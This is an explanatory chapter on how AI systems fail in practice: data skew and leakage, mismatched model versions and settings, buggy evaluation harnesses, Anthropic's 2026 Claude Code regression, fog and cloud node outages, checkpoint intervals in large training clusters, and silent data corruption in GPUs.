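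Companies that recommend videos and posts are familiar with this kind of skew. *USDB* (2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance frequently see models improve in offline tests and then do worse in live ones. A main reason is that the user history available at prediction time differs from the history in the training data. If a viewer finishes a long video at 10:00 but the signal arrives at 10:20, a recommendation made at 10:05 cannot use it, but a training example built that night may include it.

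*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's engineers checked for skew when they rebuilt the site's feed ranking. They scored the same recorded sessions offline and online and compared the results. The comparison exposed numerous bugs in the online system, and fixing them narrowed the gap. Zinkevich recommends the same test, since an example should get exactly the same score in both places and a discrepancy probably means an engineering error.

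His preferred fix is to save the features at serving time and train on those. YouTube did this for its home page, which significantly improved quality and simplified the code. Saved copies of long user histories take up a lot of storage, so ByteDance saves only the most recent actions and their timestamps and rebuilds the rest from its archive.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or test data include information that will not be available at prediction time. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes the most harmful form in recommendation systems, in which training examples include actions the user took after the request. The model learns to rely on these actions, so it scores well offline but does worse in live use, where they are not available.

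A factory can make the same mistake. Suppose the printer's database records whether an inspector sent a circuit for rework. That field predicts bad circuits almost perfectly in the historical data, because inspectors filled it in after finding the defect, but it is always empty for a new circuit.

Test examples can also leak into training. The printer's pipeline makes altered copies of recorded samples, and if engineers split the data after that step, copies of one circuit can end up in both the training set and the test set. The test score is then too high, because the model has already seen some of the circuits. Splitting the data before making the copies prevents this. Zinkevich also advises splitting by date, so that a model trained on data up to 5 January is tested on data from 6 January onwards.

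### Wrong versions, settings and libraries

The many parts of a pipeline have to match. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 160 papers and code repositories. It lists outdated models and wrong file paths among the faults at the deployment stage, and also describes failures that occur when an outside interface changes or becomes incompatible.

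The system can keep running when the model and its settings file don't match. If the plant retrains its model after normal sheath gas flow has settled at 54 but releases it with the old settings file, the new network will receive a flow value of +2 for every ordinary circuit. Both files are valid, and each worked with the file it was originally paired with.

Libraries can cause failures by running the same model differently. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. In one, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, without any warning. Its developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause. The model's weights were sound, but vLLM was misapplying a rule about which earlier tokens the model should use.

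Errors in the general logic of the serving programs were the largest group of causes in the study, at 30.6%. Another 25.5% were errors in how the serving software defined or configured a model. The rest came from low-level computing routines and from rounding in low-precision arithmetic. In about half the cases, developers compared the faulty program's results with those of a trusted reference program, but had to line up the intermediate values by hand.

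A deliberate change can also do damage if engineers make it too suddenly. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) reports that removing 50 features from a live recommendation system reduced online performance by 0.83% when engineers switched them all off at once, and by 0.37% when they faded them out gradually. After an abrupt removal, the model needed 7 to 10 billion more training examples to recover.

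### A bad release: Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse, as *Fortune* reported on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered a model.

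| Change | In effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons ("high" to "medium") | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code; a 3% drop on one evaluation |

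Anthropic chose the lower default deliberately, and the software applied it correctly. Long reasoning had sometimes made the program seem frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would reduce quality only slightly. Users disagreed, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default.

An ordinary bug caused the loss of old reasoning. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model continued its task with less and less record of why it had chosen each step. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change to how the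 program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Finding the cause took over a week.

The length instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic's engineers found the 3% drop by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations.

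The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that at first it could not easily tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The account is the company's own, but it is unusually specific about dates, causes and missed checks. After the failures, Anthropic promised to evaluate every prompt change more broadly, have more staff use the public version, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

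### What developers reported in the first large fault taxonomy

The best-known catalogue of such faults, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), predates today's language-model products. To compile it, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 discussions and code changes from GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the 375 faults they collected into 92 types under five headings: the model, its tensors (arrays of numbers) and inputs, training (the largest), the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming framework.

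Online posts were mostly about code that would not run, and the most common fault was an array of the wrong shape. The interviewees talked more about missing preprocessing, poorly chosen network structures and too little training data. These problems are hard to fix by posting a question, which is probably why they seldom appeared online.

The researchers then asked 21 other developers which faults they had met.

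| Fault category | Share who had met it |
|---|---|
| Training data | 95% |
| Preprocessing of training data | 86% |
| Settings chosen before training, such as learning rate | 86% |
| Validation and testing | 60% |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% |

Twenty-one people are too few for precise percentages, and having met a fault once is weak evidence of how often it occurs. The taxonomy also covers building a system more than running one, and it leaves out ordinary programming errors, which may well be the majority. Of 100 randomly checked bug-related items from the GitHub projects, 97 were unrelated to the deep-learning framework. Researchers still use the taxonomy as a checklist, for example in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024).

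### When the evaluation is wrong

Faults in validation and testing were some way down that list, but they deserve attention because teams use evaluation to catch the other faults. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses, the programs that run a model on test cases and compute its scores. The researchers gathered 19,638 reports that users had filed on GitHub and kept the 16,560 about running an evaluation. They checked a language model's labels against their own on a sample, then used the model to sort the reports by cause.

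| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Feature not yet built | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or state | 17.2% |
| Wrong calculation | 8.3% |
| Change or outage in an outside library or service | 7.6% |
| Configuration error | 7.0% |
| Incompatible environment | 5.2% |
| Design that blocks a needed change | 3.3% |
| Components that disagree on data format | 3.0% |
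| Mishandled memory or other resources | 2.9% |

Nearly half of the reports are feature requests or complaints about documentation, which are not faults in the sense used here. The shares also don't reflect how severe the reports are. Only one report in twelve is about a wrong calculation, but this is probably the most dangerous category because the harness still prints a believable score.

One such bug affected a metric called mean IoU, in a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. IoU stands for "intersection over union" and measures how well a region marked by a model matches the true one. With TP for correctly marked pixels, FP for wrongly marked ones and FN for missed ones,

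IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The library left false positives (FP) out of its formula for intersection over union (IoU), so it computed recall instead. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and a model marks 400, including those 100. The true IoU is 100/400, or 0.25, but the faulty code reports 1.0. It would also give a perfect score to a model that marked the whole image as defective. A user found the bug by comparing the result with another implementation.

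Zhao and colleagues also describe an evaluation harness that misjudged more than 8,000 answers on a test of social bias because its code assumed fixed positions for the "unknown" answers. The same harness scored one model at either 0.615 or 0.070 on a set of trivia questions, depending on which program ran the model.

A fault in evaluation does harm by letting other faults reach users. If a team prepares 50 releases a year, 10 of them seriously flawed, and its evaluation stops 9 of those 10, one flawed release reaches users. If a scoring bug lets everything pass, all 10 do. A bug that raises every score by the same amount does less damage, because the team can still see when a new version is worse than the old one. It matters mainly if the team releases any version that scores above a fixed threshold.

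A test can give a correct score and still miss a fault if it does not follow the same path as live requests. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual ship movements, includes a drill with a deliberately faulty model release. The bug was in the code that prepares features for live requests, so the release still passed the test on held-out data, with a perfect AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 1.0000. A "shadow" comparison, which checks a new version's scores before users depend on them, rejected the release because the average difference was 0.61 and the limit was 0.05. The engineers built the test data so that the release would pass, so the AUC does not show how well a real model would perform. The drill shows why a team needs a check that runs through the serving code.

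Small drops in accuracy are also hard to distinguish from chance. A model that answers 80% of 200 test questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points could easily be mistaken for random variation. With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. Only 22.8% of the harnesses in Zhao and colleagues' study report this uncertainty, and only 8.8% can alert a team when a score drops between runs.

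## How do fog and cloud failures stop or slow an AI system?

Even with good data and a correct model, an AI system needs a computer to run the model and a network to deliver the result. Computers crash, overheat and lose power, and networks break or become congested. Most of these faults leave a missing or late answer, so people notice them sooner than faults in the data or the pipeline. Silent data corruption is the exception, because the faulty hardware keeps computing and returns wrong results. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from errors that halt execution.

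### What the application receives

The application that asked for a prediction may get no answer, a late answer, or an answer computed from partial input.

| Fault | What happens | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|
| Node crash | The operating system or the prediction program stops | No answer until a restart or a replacement |
| Overheating | The processor lowers its clock speed, then shuts down | Late answers, then none |
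| Exhausted memory | The computer moves data to slower storage, then stops a program | Late answers, then none |
| Power loss | Everything on the same supply stops at once | No answer, possibly from several nodes |
| Broken link | The node runs but cannot send or receive | No answer, or one that lacks some inputs |
| Flooded link | Messages wait in line, and some get dropped | Late answers or partial input |
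| Overload | Tasks arrive faster than the node can finish them | Answers that arrive later and later |

An overheating computer slows down before it stops. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built a family of language models, reports that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because higher midday temperatures affected the voltage and clock speed of the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation in AI).

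Memory can also run out slowly. Suppose the printer's prediction program has a leak and fails to release 2 megabytes after each circuit. A fog node with 4,000 megabytes free will run out after 2,000 circuits, which is about 11 hours at 20 seconds per circuit. A restart clears the memory, but the node will run out again about 11 hours later.

A dead node and a broken link look the same from the cloud. In *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (Jenhani, Razmi and Jukan, 2026), every device regularly sends the server a "heartbeat" message, and the server treats a device as failed when no heartbeat arrives within a set time. If that limit is short, the server will mistake brief congestion for a crash. If it is long, the application goes without answers for longer after a real crash.

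A link can also lose part of the input. If the vibration trace goes missing on its way to the fog node, the node can either wait for it, which delays the answer, or fill the gap with an estimate, which creates a data fault.

A fog node can become overloaded even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose two nodes share 60 incoming tasks a second, and each takes 20 milliseconds per task, so it can finish 50 a second. If one crashes, the other receives all 60 and falls behind by 10 every second. After a minute, 600 tasks are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 seconds. If applications also resend requests that timed out, the backlog grows faster.

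Delays build up even below full capacity, because tasks arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random task lengths, the average time from arrival to answer is

T = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per task and ρ is the share of the time the node is busy. With s at 20 milliseconds, T is 40 milliseconds for a node that is busy half the time, 100 at 80% and 400 at 95%. A node that looks well used on a dashboard may therefore already be too slow for its job.

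### Why a late answer can be a failure

The acceptable delay depends on the task. If the printer's classifier only decides which finished circuits an inspector should look at, a delay of a minute hardly matters. Tuli, Mirhakimi and colleagues (2022), in *AI Augmented Edge and Fog Computing*, put the limit for time-critical work such as traffic surveillance at roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds.

In a control task, a late correction can be worse than no correction. Suppose a program on a fog node also adjusts the printer's sheath gas. Every second it reads how far the flow is from its target and corrects by that full amount. At second 0 a disturbance pushes the flow 4 units too high. The table gives the error in the following seconds, depending on how old the reading is when the correction takes effect.

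| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading 1 second old | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Reading 2 seconds old | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 | 4 | 12 |

When the reading is one second old, the program keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and the flow swings back and forth forever. With a two-second delay, the swings grow. Each correction is right for the reading it was based on, so a check on the program's answers would find nothing wrong. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, this is a timing failure with correct content. A gentler program that removed a quarter of the error each second would settle the flow under either delay, but would take longer to correct an ordinary disturbance.

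Jin and colleagues say that a control system may lose stability unless enough data circulates consistently. They built a prototype with four industrial uses and describe the risks they foresee from delays in two of them. Unpredictable delays in process control can disrupt a production line or spoil the product, and late position updates between robots can lead to collisions. They give no count of actual accidents.

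### Models split between device, fog and cloud

Fog nodes fail for the same reasons as cloud servers but have fewer spare resources. Tuli and colleagues point out that many edge devices run on batteries or solar power. A slow processor can still finish a large job given more time, but a shortage of memory is much harder to work around. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) list unstable links, so a device must be able to work alone for a while. They also list mixed hardware and software, which make devices hard to coordinate. In the network that Jenhani and colleagues simulated, one type of board has 256 kilobytes of working memory and another has more than thirty times as much.

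When a neural network is too large for one such device, engineers can split it across several computers. The device computes the early layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to a fog node. The fog node computes the next layers and sends its own result on towards the cloud. The device doesn't have to send all its raw data to the cloud, but the network now depends on every computer in the chain working.

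Yousefpour, Devic and colleagues (2019), in *Guardians of the Deep Fog*, studied what happens when a node fails in a neural network split across several machines. Their example network uses body-worn sensors to tell which of 12 activities, such as sitting or running, a person is doing. It has ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output), with one on an edge node, two on a first fog node, three on a second fog node and four in the cloud. If the second fog node fails, its three layers are lost and the four cloud layers receive no input. The system can then only guess, and a random guess among 12 activities is right about 8% of the time.

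deepFogGuard, a remedy for node failures, adds a link from each node to the node after the next one. If the second fog node fails, the first fog node's activations still reach the cloud. The cloud layers can accept them because every hidden layer has the same width, 250 units, and because the researchers trained the network with the extra links. In their test, the three nodes below the cloud were available 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. All three were up together only 61% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80), and the ordinary network guessed for the rest. The extra links raised average accuracy by almost 16%.

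A year later, Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *ResiliNet* that the links alone were often not enough, because the network had not been trained to use them with a node missing. They added "failout", which switches off each node at random during training, with a probability of 10% in their main tests. The later layers learn to work with activations that have skipped a step. ResiliNet also uses the extra links only after a failure, which saves bandwidth. The table gives accuracy on the activity task.

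| Failed node | Assumed chance | No extra links | Extra links | Extra links and failout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.43% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Edge node | 7.01% | 8.0% | 64.4% | 93.3% |
| First fog node | 3.64% | 8.0% | 22.5% | 95.6% |
| Second fog node | 0.88% | 8.1% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| Edge and first fog node | 0.32% | 7.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 86.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

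None of these methods helps when two neighbouring nodes fail, because each link skips only one node. The gain also depends on the network. In an image-recognition test, losing the second of three nodes cut accuracy from about 88% to 59% with failout and to 63% with the links alone.

These two papers are old, and the networks in them are small. The researchers simulated the crashes, chose the failure rates themselves, and assumed that the sensors and the cloud never failed. The main result, that a network can be trained in advance to tolerate the loss of a computer, is still useful.

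Jenhani and colleagues published a test of a different remedy in November 2026. When a device fails, the server sends a copy of that device's layers to one that still works. The researchers simulated networks of 5, 10 and 15 small boards running an image classifier and tried every combination of up to five failures (four in the smallest network), except those that included the device with the sensor. The server found a workable arrangement in 73.3% of cases with 5 devices, 94.2% with 10 and 100% with 15.

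The 73.3% is 11 combinations out of 15, with the loss of four devices weighted the same as the loss of one, so it understates the chance of recovering from a typical failure. When four of the five devices failed, the last one lacked the memory for the whole model. Speed is a bigger worry. With 15 devices, the repaired chain took 2.4 seconds per image on average, and 3.4 seconds after the researchers slowed the links by up to 75%. Neither figure includes the time to send the copied layers, and both are far too long for a control task with a 100-millisecond limit.

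A system tolerates device failures better when its devices work in parallel than when they work in a chain. *SlimEdge*, a 2025 system in which each device contributes its own view of an object, met its accuracy target of 82.65% in a simulation with 4 of 12 devices offline. Its target with all 12 working is 86.33%, so the application should expect somewhat worse answers when devices fail. *Failure-Resilient Distributed Inference with Model Compression over Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (2024) describes a scheme that puts copies of the same small model on a group of devices, so that if one crashes or times out, another can answer.

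Engineers now split language models in the same way, and the network links are a weak point there too. *WISP* (2026) argues that sending these systems' large activations over wireless networks often takes so long that it cancels the time saved by sharing the computation. *Splitwise* (2025) saves the state at the point where the model is split, so when a connection drops, the system retries at growing intervals and resumes from that state.

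### Parts in series, spare parts and shared causes

Availability is the share of the time that a part works. It depends on how often the part fails and how long the repair takes:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

For nodes near data centres, Yousefpour and colleagues use an average of 3,521 hours between failures and 71 hours to repair, which gives 98%.

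If a prediction needs three parts that each work 99% of the time, say a fog node, a link and a cloud service, and they fail independently, then all three work

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

of the time. Each part is down for less than four days a year, but the chain is down for nearly eleven. Longer chains do worse. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon*, apply the same arithmetic to a language-model service on 40 nodes. At 99.5% availability each node is down for about seven minutes a day, yet there is an 18% chance that at least one is down at any given moment.

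Spare parts have the opposite effect. Suppose five fog nodes each work 95% of the time and any one of them can do the job. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are down is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about ten seconds a year. But if all five draw on one power supply that is out 1% of the time, the service is down at least 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A sixth node on the same supply would make almost no difference. A second, independent supply that is also out 1% of the time would cut the loss from power to about 53 minutes a year.

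A common cause is one fault that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply, network switch, cooling system or software update. The skip links in deepFogGuard are especially exposed to common causes because they cannot get around the edge node and the first fog node failing together. The 2019 paper calculates the chance of each combination of failures by multiplying the nodes' separate probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If the edge node and the first fog node shared a power supply that was out 2% of the time, they would fail together at least 2% of the time, six times as often as assumed in the activity test.

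The spare nodes must also be able to carry the load. If the plant needs four of its five nodes to keep up with production, enough are running only 97.7% of the time, even with perfectly reliable power. That is better than a single node at 95%, but far from the ten seconds of downtime a year.

### One crash in a language-model service

Cloud services for large language models spread each request over many GPUs that work in step, so a crash on one can stall the rest. The delay comes mainly from restarting the failed worker (the program that runs on a GPU) and, in some cases, from recomputing the intermediate results for every earlier token, which the server keeps in memory and loses in the crash.

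Zhang and colleagues measured both for a 32-layer model on vLLM. A restart took 24 seconds, and each layer needed about 0.58 milliseconds per token. If a worker crashes after 1,000 tokens of an answer, the stall is roughly

24 + 1,000 × 32 × 0.00058 ≈ 43 seconds

A crash near the end of a long answer loses more work than one at the start. Tarragon sends requests to healthy workers and keeps a running copy of the intermediate results elsewhere. It cut the stall from about 64 seconds, in a baseline modelled on an existing design, to 0.3–0.4 seconds. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a smaller gain for another service, from 83.1 seconds for a full restart to 10.2 seconds. In the worst case, when a machine had to take over a different role and load parameters from disk, the saving was only 36.6%. Both results come from the teams that built the systems.

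### Interruptions in large training clusters

Training is harder to protect than inference because the parameters change at every step. Each GPU in a training run computes part of the update, and the GPUs must then exchange results before any can continue. If one fails, the whole job may have to restart.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, its engineers counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. The unplanned ones came every 3.1 hours on average.

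| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Other GPU parts, including cooling | 42 | 10% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Other machine parts, such as disks and power supplies | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 2% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% |
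| Outside software or service | 2 | 0.5% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts in Meta's paper, because some of the percentages it prints don match those counts. The paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. GPU problems of all kinds come to 64%, not the 58.7% in its text. The paper puts confirmed and suspected hardware problems together at about 78%.

Few of the interruptions delayed the job much. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and the job spent over 90% of its time on useful training. It therefore lost less than 130 hours over the 54 days, an average of less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions.

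A newer, much smaller cluster had a similar failure rate per GPU. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs that trained a language model in late 2025. Five were faults in the links between GPUs in the same machine, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped out, two were unreachable machines, and one was a GPU execution error. The other five included cases of slow performance. Seventeen failures are too few to rank the causes. Lablup also quotes figures from ByteDance's clusters, where memory errors were the most common cause, at 38.9%.

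Dividing total GPU time by the number of failures gives one interruption per 5.8 years of GPU time for Llama 3 and one per 4.5 years for Lablup's cluster. At the Llama 3 rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes, which matches an estimate Lablup quotes. Network link failures alone could cause interruptions that often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of that size would probably come within half an hour.

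These projections are rough because clusters differ and people count failures differently. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs, or one failure per 0.9 GPU-years, about six times the Llama 3 rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance figures for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs that had 38,236 explicit failures and spent 97% of its time on effective training. The lost 3% is about 65 hours, or six seconds per failure, so most of those failures cannot have stopped the run.

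Some faulty machines keep working but slow down. If 16,383 GPUs finish a step in 10 seconds and one takes 13, the step takes 13 seconds for all of them. Such machines are hard to find because they may report no error. Lablup's operators found theirs only by comparing speeds between sessions. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators took a machine out of use. Lablup also cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs, in which slow machines affected 59% of large jobs, which finished 34.59% later on average. Network congestion can have the same effect, and *MCCL* reports that these episodes last 72 minutes on average.

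Some problems appear only in large clusters. Lablup's cluster had a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but never in tests with two to four. During the Llama 3 run, thousands of GPUs would pause or resume together, for example while waiting for a save to finish, and the data centre's power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

### How often to save a checkpoint

To limit the work lost in a crash, a training job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the rest of the training state. After a crash, the job returns to the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes more time.

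Let C be the time that a save takes, M the average time between failures, and τ the working time between saves. Saving costs C for every τ of work, a fraction C/τ. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys τ/2 of work, and this happens once every M, which makes a fraction τ/(2M). The total loss is

L = C/τ + τ/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −C/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero. Solving for τ gives

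τ = √(2CM)

and putting this back into L gives a smallest loss of √(2C/M). The table applies these formulas to the Llama 3 failure rate (one every 186 minutes) and to the projected rate for 100,000 GPUs. The save times are illustrative.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 186 minutes | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 3% |
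| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 7.7 minutes | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 5 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 7% |

The interval between saves does not have to be exact, since doubling the best interval increases the lost time by only a quarter. The formula assumes that saves are short compared with the time between failures, and that failures occur at random at a steady rate. The second assumption is doubtful in a cluster where a few machines cause many of the failures.

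*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a training run that lost a substantial amount of progress when it went back to earlier checkpoints. A month later the developers trained a model with 123 billion parameters, saved checkpoints more often and lost less progress. They had also improved the software and made jobs save their results before a deliberate stop, so the more frequent checkpoints were not the only reason for the smaller loss.

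The formula leaves out the restart, which takes the same time whatever the interval. Lablup's automatic recovery waited a median of 11 minutes between attempts, and only 4 of its 12 series of attempts succeeded. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours when people did the work. On 504 GPUs, with more than three days between failures, a downtime of 1.9 hours loses about 2% of the time. A cluster that failed every 30 minutes would fail again before it finished recovering.

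Large clusters therefore need faster ways to save and restart. One is to keep each GPU's checkpoint in the memory of other GPUs instead of on disk, so that a spare machine that is already running can read it directly. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* reports that Google DeepMind used a similar strategy to train its Gemini models. Some jobs can recover from certain failures without a checkpoint. *All is Not Lost* (2025) considers training in which several machines hold the same part of the model, so a replacement can copy the parameters from a machine that is still working. Both methods need at least one copy to survive. If a power cut takes down every machine holding the same data, only the checkpoint on disk is left.

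## How can infrastructure produce wrong answers without stopping?

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, so the program uses the number as if it were right. If the processor in the printer's fog node miscalculates the standardized sheath gas flow, the classifier receives a wrong input even though the sensor, the stored reading, the code and the model are all sound.

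Software and configuration errors, as well as faulty chips, can cause such failures. In August 2025 a routing mistake, a server setting and a compiler error at Anthropic made some of its Claude models give worse answers for weeks while the service kept running.

### Why the hardware reports nothing

Meta (2025) sorts hardware faults into static, transient and silent errors. A device with a static error does not power on, and a simple health check finds it. Transient errors appear and disappear with changes in load or temperature, but they usually leave a trace, such as a crash. In a silent error, the chip computes a wrong result and leaves no trace.

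Computer memory commonly protects stored data with error-correcting codes, which keep a few extra bits beside each block of data. The usual kind can repair one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes can miss three or more flipped bits and do not catch mistakes in the calculation itself. If a circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores the 5 without detecting an error.

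Radiation can cause a one-time bit flip in a healthy chip, but defects in the chips themselves are now the bigger worry. Meta says engineers had reduced radiation-type errors to about one fault per million devices, whereas silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. It attributes the higher rate to the denser circuits of AI chips. Some defects arise in manufacturing and others from wear, and many appear only at certain voltages or temperatures, or when the chip processes certain numbers.

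*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year after they did. The defective GPUs' error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes data-processing software that checks whether a file's size is greater than zero before decompressing it. If the processor wrongly computes the size as zero, the software skips a good file as though it were empty. Meta traced missing rows in one job to a single wrong computation.

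### Why it matters which bit flips

The damage from one flipped bit ranges from nothing measurable to a number with 39 digits. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number F. Its value is normally

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F / 2²³)

For 0.5, E is 126, which is 01111110 in binary, and F is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit turns E into 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷.

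| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The second exponent bit of 0.5 is already 1, so flipping it makes the number smaller. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the general rule that flipping exponent bit j, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (top), multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same amount if the bit was 1. For the top bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The top bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which covers most of the values in a neural network. Flipping it does even more damage to numbers from 1 up to 2 than to 0.5, because it fills the exponent with ones, the pattern reserved for infinity and NaN. The number 1.0 becomes infinity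 and 1.5 becomes NaN.

Language models usually train with 16-bit numbers. The popular bfloat16 format keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so flipping the top one is just as dangerous. It has only seven fraction bits, and flipping the lowest changes 0.5 by about 0.004.

### How one wrong gradient reaches every worker

In the most common form of large-scale training, each worker holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its own examples. The workers then average their gradients and apply the same update. Suppose four workers all compute a gradient of 0.5 for some parameter, and a fault changes one of the four to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The average becomes about 4.3 × 10³⁷, and all four workers use it. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them does not reveal the fault.

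Most training programs use a safeguard called gradient clipping. The program computes the overall size of the gradients, ‖g‖, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies every gradient by τ/‖g‖. This prevents an enormous step, but it shrinks the correct gradients along with any corrupted one. If one bad value raises ‖g‖ to 1,000 and the limit is 1, every correct gradient shrinks by 99.9% for that step.

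A larger fault can defeat gradient clipping. The square of 4.3 × 10³⁷ is too big for a 32-bit number, so the gradient norm ‖g‖ becomes infinite. Dividing the clipping threshold τ by infinity gives 0, and Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping then sets all the gradients to zero. The optimizer still updates the parameters, using only its record of earlier gradients. The researchers infer that zeroing the gradients in a large cluster would discard one step's work by thousands of GPUs, but they ran their experiments on a single GPU.

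The outcome was worse without gradient clipping. The usual optimizers divide each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. One huge gradient can push that average to infinity, where it stays, so every later update to that parameter is zero. In one test, a single corrupted gradient froze training this way.

Meta describes two common outcomes in its own clusters. In one, the fault produces a NaN, which spreads from one chip to the whole cluster and stops the job. This resembles model singularity, but the model's design did not cause it. In the other, the wrong gradient lies within the normal range, so training seems to continue but the model stops improving. It can take weeks or months for anyone to notice, and by then the saved checkpoints may be corrupt too.

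### How much harm does it do? The experiments of 2026

Researchers can train on chips known to be faulty, as *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) did, but they cannot choose when or where such a chip will make an error. Most studies therefore inject faults into healthy hardware or into a simulation.

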